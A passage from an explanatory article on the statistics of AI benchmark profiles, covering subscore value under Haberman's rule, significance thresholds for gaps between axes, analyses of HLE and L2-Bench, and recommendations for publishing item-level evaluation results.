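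The gap required between two scores also depends on the number of comparisons. Nine axes make 36 pairs, so even if a model is equally good on all nine, about two pairs will differ by more than the 13-point threshold on average. A model with a true score of 70 on every axis, measured with 100 items each, would typically show a gap of about 14 points between its highest and lowest scores. Someone who picks out the lowest score in a finished chart is in effect making all 36 comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 36, which raises the required gap to about 21 points. An evaluator who chose one pair of axes before seeing the results can still use the 13-point threshold.

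*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends publishing a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread across the parts of a benchmark. Such a measure is useful if readers also know how uneven the scores would look by chance.

### When a part of a test deserves its own score

About 80% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed come with scores for subsets of their items. Exam boards publish similar scores, called subscores, because candidates want to know their strengths and weaknesses.

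Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show how unreliable short subscores can be. They divided the mathematics and science questions from an American exam for future primary school teachers into three roughly equivalent tests, each with ten questions per subject. On one test, 373 people got 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, so they seemed to be better at science. On each of the other two tests, only about half of them scored higher in science than in mathematics.

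Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the test-taker's true score on that part of the test, as classical test theory defines it.

A total score can predict someone's true science score better than their science score does. The total is based on more questions, so luck affects it less, and people who are good at science also tend to be good at the other subjects. In the teachers' data, science scores on one short test correlated 0.42 with science scores on another, but 0.50 with total scores on that other test.

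Haberman's rule compares two values of the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). PRMSE is the share of the squared error that a prediction removes, compared with predicting the average for everyone. It is 0 for a prediction no better than that average and 1 for a perfect one.

- The PRMSE of the subscore equals its reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between test-takers and not from luck.
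- The PRMSE of the total is the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore.

Suppose many models take a test with a coding part and a law part. Each part's scores have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from true differences and 20 from luck, so both subscores have a reliability of 0.80. If the true scores correlate at 0.9, their covariance is 0.9 × 80 = 72. The total then has a variance of 100 + 100 + 2 × 72 = 344, and its covariance with the true coding score is 80 + 72 = 152. The PRMSE of the total is 152² / (80 × 344), or 0.84. This is higher than the coding subscore's reliability of 0.80, so the coding subscore adds no value.

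If the true scores correlate at only 0.6, the same calculation gives the total a PRMSE of 0.69, and the coding subscore is worth reporting. Nobody can observe true scores, but an evaluator can estimate their correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the first case, this is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

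value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation

The correlation is between the true subscore and the true score on the rest of the test. A ratio above 1 means the subscore adds value. For the coding subscore, the formula gives a ratio of 0.96 if the correlation is 0.9 and 1.16 if it is 0.6. Feinberg and Wainer derived the formula from simulated exams, and it closely matches results from real ones.

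Sinharay and colleagues report a survey of 25 exams, in which 16 had no subscore that added value under Haberman's rule and the other nine had only some that did. Simulations suggest that, to add value, a subscore needs at least about 20 items and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. A subscore with many items can still fail. In a reading test for American fifth-graders, the vocabulary subscore had 55 items and a reliability of 0.85, but it failed because the total score's PRMSE was higher, at 0.87.

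A subscore that fails can still improve an estimate. Sinharay and colleagues describe an imaginary candidate who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. Her mathematics score alone predicts a true mathematics score of 13.1, her total alone predicts 18.3, and a weighted combination of the two predicts 14.4. In all four subjects on that exam, such combinations were more accurate than either the subscore or the total alone.

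The same method could make scores on the short axes of an AI profile more stable. However, its weights come from how scores are related among the other models, so the estimate depends on which other models are included. The method also pulls an unusual model towards the typical shape, which is a drawback if the profile is meant to find unusual models.

Like factor analysis, Haberman's rule can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. In the earlier example of coding and diagrams, the total predicts the diagram scores perfectly, so a separate diagram score would add no value under the rule. An evaluator can report such a weakness once for the whole group.

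### Eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Nobody seems to have published an application of Haberman's rule to an AI benchmark. One difficulty is that reliabilities and correlations have to be estimated from the models tested, which may number only a few dozen. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't account for the uncertainty in these estimates. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to add statistical tests that do.

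The closest AI study is *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026). Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) sorts its expert questions into eight subject categories. Sharma and colleagues tested whether these categories correspond to separate abilities, using 29 models and 428 multiple-choice items without images.

They first checked whether models tended to solve and fail the same items within a subject. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three largest principal components, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data with only one ability. This did not count as evidence of separate abilities, which required more than 4.2%. In simulations, the test would detect two abilities with a correlation of 0.8 about 79% of the time, but two with a correlation of 0.9 only about a third of the time.

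Another check, however, gave evidence against a single ability. The median rank correlation between models' scores in different subjects was 0.43, while a single ability would produce about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the simulations with one ability gave a value as low as 0.43. Sharma and colleagues still conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities, although small differences between subjects may exist. Their conclusion seems right for the multiple-choice items, because chemistry has only 22 of them and engineering 18. One more correct answer in engineering raises a model's score by almost 6 percentage points.

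### Are the profiles in L2-Bench flat?

L2-Bench, from July 2026, has much more evidence for each axis. Edgell and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University Press, wrote 1,000 tasks on designing English lessons for speakers of other languages. The tasks cover 12 competencies, such as planning lessons, giving feedback and acting as a conversation partner. Nine models attempted every task three times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer against a list of criteria.

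Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 85.5%, with a 95% interval of 84.9% to 86.2%. GPT 5.4 scored 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.4%. Each competency has a wider interval because it has only about a twelfth of the tasks. If the tasks are evenly divided and scores vary about as much within each competency as overall, the interval for Opus is about 2.3 points either way, and a gap between two competencies chosen in advance must be more than about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from noise. That threshold is much lower than the 13 points in the example with right-or-wrong items, mainly because partial credit makes the task scores vary less.

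Edgell and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether each model's profile was flat. The test ranks a model's scores on all the tasks and checks whether the average rank differs between competencies by more than expected by chance. With 12 competencies, a test statistic above 19.7 is significant at the 5% level. The statistics ranged from 100 for Opus to 190 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the test rejected flatness for all nine models. Using one test per model also avoids comparing all 66 pairs of competencies separately.

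The competencies explained 9% of the variance in Opus's task scores and 19% in those of Magistral Small, the weakest model. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks within the same competency. Opus's average score on a competency predicts fairly little about how it will do on a particular task.

Edgell and colleagues conclude that the competency profile is a genuine and model-specific source of variation. Their results show that each model's average scores differ between competencies, but not that the shape of the profile is specific to the model. All nine models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities, and worse at conversation, giving feedback and evaluating performance. Harder tasks for some competencies are as plausible an explanation for this shared pattern as the models' abilities.

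A better test would be whether the gap between two competencies differs between models. Suppose one model scores 90 on planning and 80 on conversation, and another scores 80 and 70. Neither profile is flat, but both have the same shape. If the second model scored 75 and 85 instead, harder conversation tasks could not easily explain the difference in shape, because both models attempted the same tasks.

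L2-Bench has some evidence of this kind. GPT 5.4 ranked second overall, but three lower-ranked models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5, did better as conversation partners. GPT 5.4 scored 5.4 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in curriculum design but 4.7 points below it on tasks set from a learner's point of view. These reversals suggest real differences between the models, but Edgell and colleagues did not publish intervals for them.

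The choice of judge may also affect the shape of a profile. On a sample of 326 criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave the same verdict 92% of the time, but their rankings of 11 competencies by pass rate had a correlation of only 0.20. Edgell and colleagues explain that the pass rates were close together and near the maximum, so small disagreements could change the order. That is plausible, and the sample had only about 30 criteria per competency. Still, good agreement on individual verdicts doesn't guarantee agreement on the shape of a profile. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that the published intervals leave out errors by the judge.

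### Rebuilding a chart for one use

Suppose a law firm wants to use the ATLAS radar chart to decide which parts of contract review to give to a model and which to leave to its trainee lawyers. The firm could build a better profile for this purpose. Although the chart's retrieval, aggregation and reasoning axes all sound relevant, the reasoning axis is based on puzzles about arrows between points, and nobody has tested the trainees.

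It starts by writing down what it will use the results for, which determines the kind of evidence it needs. If it only wanted to choose between two models for complete reviews, one score for each on a realistic sample of contracts would be enough. To divide the work between models and trainees, it needs separate scores for each part of the work, for the trainees as well as the models.

Next, it defines three axes: finding the relevant clauses, combining figures from different parts of a contract, and drawing conclusions about who owes what. For each one, it lists what counts and what doesn't. The second axis, for example, covers adding up payments from several schedules but not deciding whether a payment is due. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators.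 The document supports both of the steps above by recommending that evaluators state their purpose, define what they are measuring and measure its components separately. However, it doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it gives no rule for deciding when a gap between components is real.

The firm then takes 300 unpublished contracts and writes one question per axis for each, so that no axis has several questions about the same contract. Two lawyers check the answer key and rate how much each question depends on each of the three skills. They rewrite any clause-finding question that requires difficult legal reasoning. They also give the models the questions without the contracts and replace any that the models can still answer.

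Before the main test, the firm fixes and records the model versions, prompt, tools and reasoning limit. The Network advises always grading every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. The firm will use one standard prompt in practice, so it tests both models with that prompt. It does any tuning on contracts that are not in the main test.

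The firm now estimates the scores. These invented results show the percentage of correct answers, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals for the difference between the models are wider than usual to allow for three comparisons.

| Part of the review | Model A | Model B | B minus A | Average of 40 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clauses | 91 (87 to 94) | 88 (84 to 91) | −3 (−8 to 2) | 94 |
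| Combining figures | 78 (73 to 82) | 88 (84 to 91) | 10 (4 to 16) | 80 |
| Drawing conclusions | 80 (75 to 84) | 79 (74 to 83) | −1 (−7 to 5) | 92 |

For a larger set of items, a statistical model that also estimates item difficulty may give better intervals. NIST, the American standards institute, tried this with 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

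Model A scores lowest on combining figures, 13 points below its score for finding clauses, and testing shows that this gap is too large to be luck. But the trainees' scores fall by 14 points between the same two axes, so the figures questions are probably harder. Compared with the trainees, A is weakest at drawing conclusions, where it is 12 points behind. Model B is better than A at combining figures, and the other two differences between the models could be chance.

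The firm can therefore give the figures to model B and leave the conclusions to the trainees, if speed and cost don't change the decision. It would need an interval for the trainees' averages before relying on small gaps, such as the 3 points between the trainees and model A on finding clauses. A dot plot with intervals would show these results clearly.

Finally, the firm checks the profile's predictions on new work. If a complete review requires one step of each kind, and errors are independent, model A should get 57% of reviews entirely right (0.91 × 0.78 × 0.80) and model B 61%. B's advantage should be largest on contracts with many payment schedules. The firm writes these predictions down, then runs both models on complete contracts that weren't in the test. If B does no better on the contracts with many schedules, the separate axis for figures isn't useful. If both models do much worse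 than predicted, the profile is probably missing an ability, such as noticing that a page is absent.

### What to publish

A reader who sees only the profile cannot repeat any of these checks. Most of the information they need would fit on Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, but the individual marks would have to go in a data file.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The intended use, and what each axis includes and leaves out | Decide whether the profile answers their question |
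| The number, source and grouping of the items on each axis, with examples | See which axes have little evidence |
| Model versions, prompts, tools, reasoning limits and number of runs | Repeat the test or compare it with their own use |
| The grading method and how often human graders agreed with it | Judge how much grading errors could matter |
| The mark for every item on every run | Recalculate the errors and try other axes |
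| Intervals for scores and differences, and the number of comparisons made | Separate likely differences from luck |
| Any links between the evaluator and the developers | Consider possible bias |

The individual marks are the most useful entry in the table. An outsider can use them to find out that one badly scanned document caused a dent in the profile, or to compare two models item by item.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that aggregate scores and a lack of access to results limit understanding. One of their recommendations, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, was to release a system's result on every test instance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same case and shows that it is practical with OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses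 to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks.

Official guidance has begun to cover reporting too. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. ISED asks evaluators to publish their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

The main objection to publishing everything is that developers may train on the items, deliberately or not. Some items could also help people build weapons or attack computers. ISED recommends keeping such material private, and says that only withholding a large proportion of a test set will substantially reduce contamination. But evaluators can publish the marks without the questions. If they also give each item's code number, axis, group and difficulty rating, readers can recalculate the errors and compare models. Readers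 still can't judge whether the items test the named capability, so a trusted outsider should inspect the questions.

### When a table of benchmark scores is better

Building a profile like the law firm's takes hundreds of checked items, and many evaluators have only the average scores that developers publish. For them, a table that uses the benchmarks' own names is better. They can justify labelling a row "GraphWalks, 128,000 tokens" but not labelling an axis "reasoning". The table should also give the number of items and the configuration for each score, and leave a blank where no result exists.

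A table is also better when an axis would have only a few items, when two axes rank the models almost identically, or when readers already know the benchmarks and want to compare a new model with an old one.
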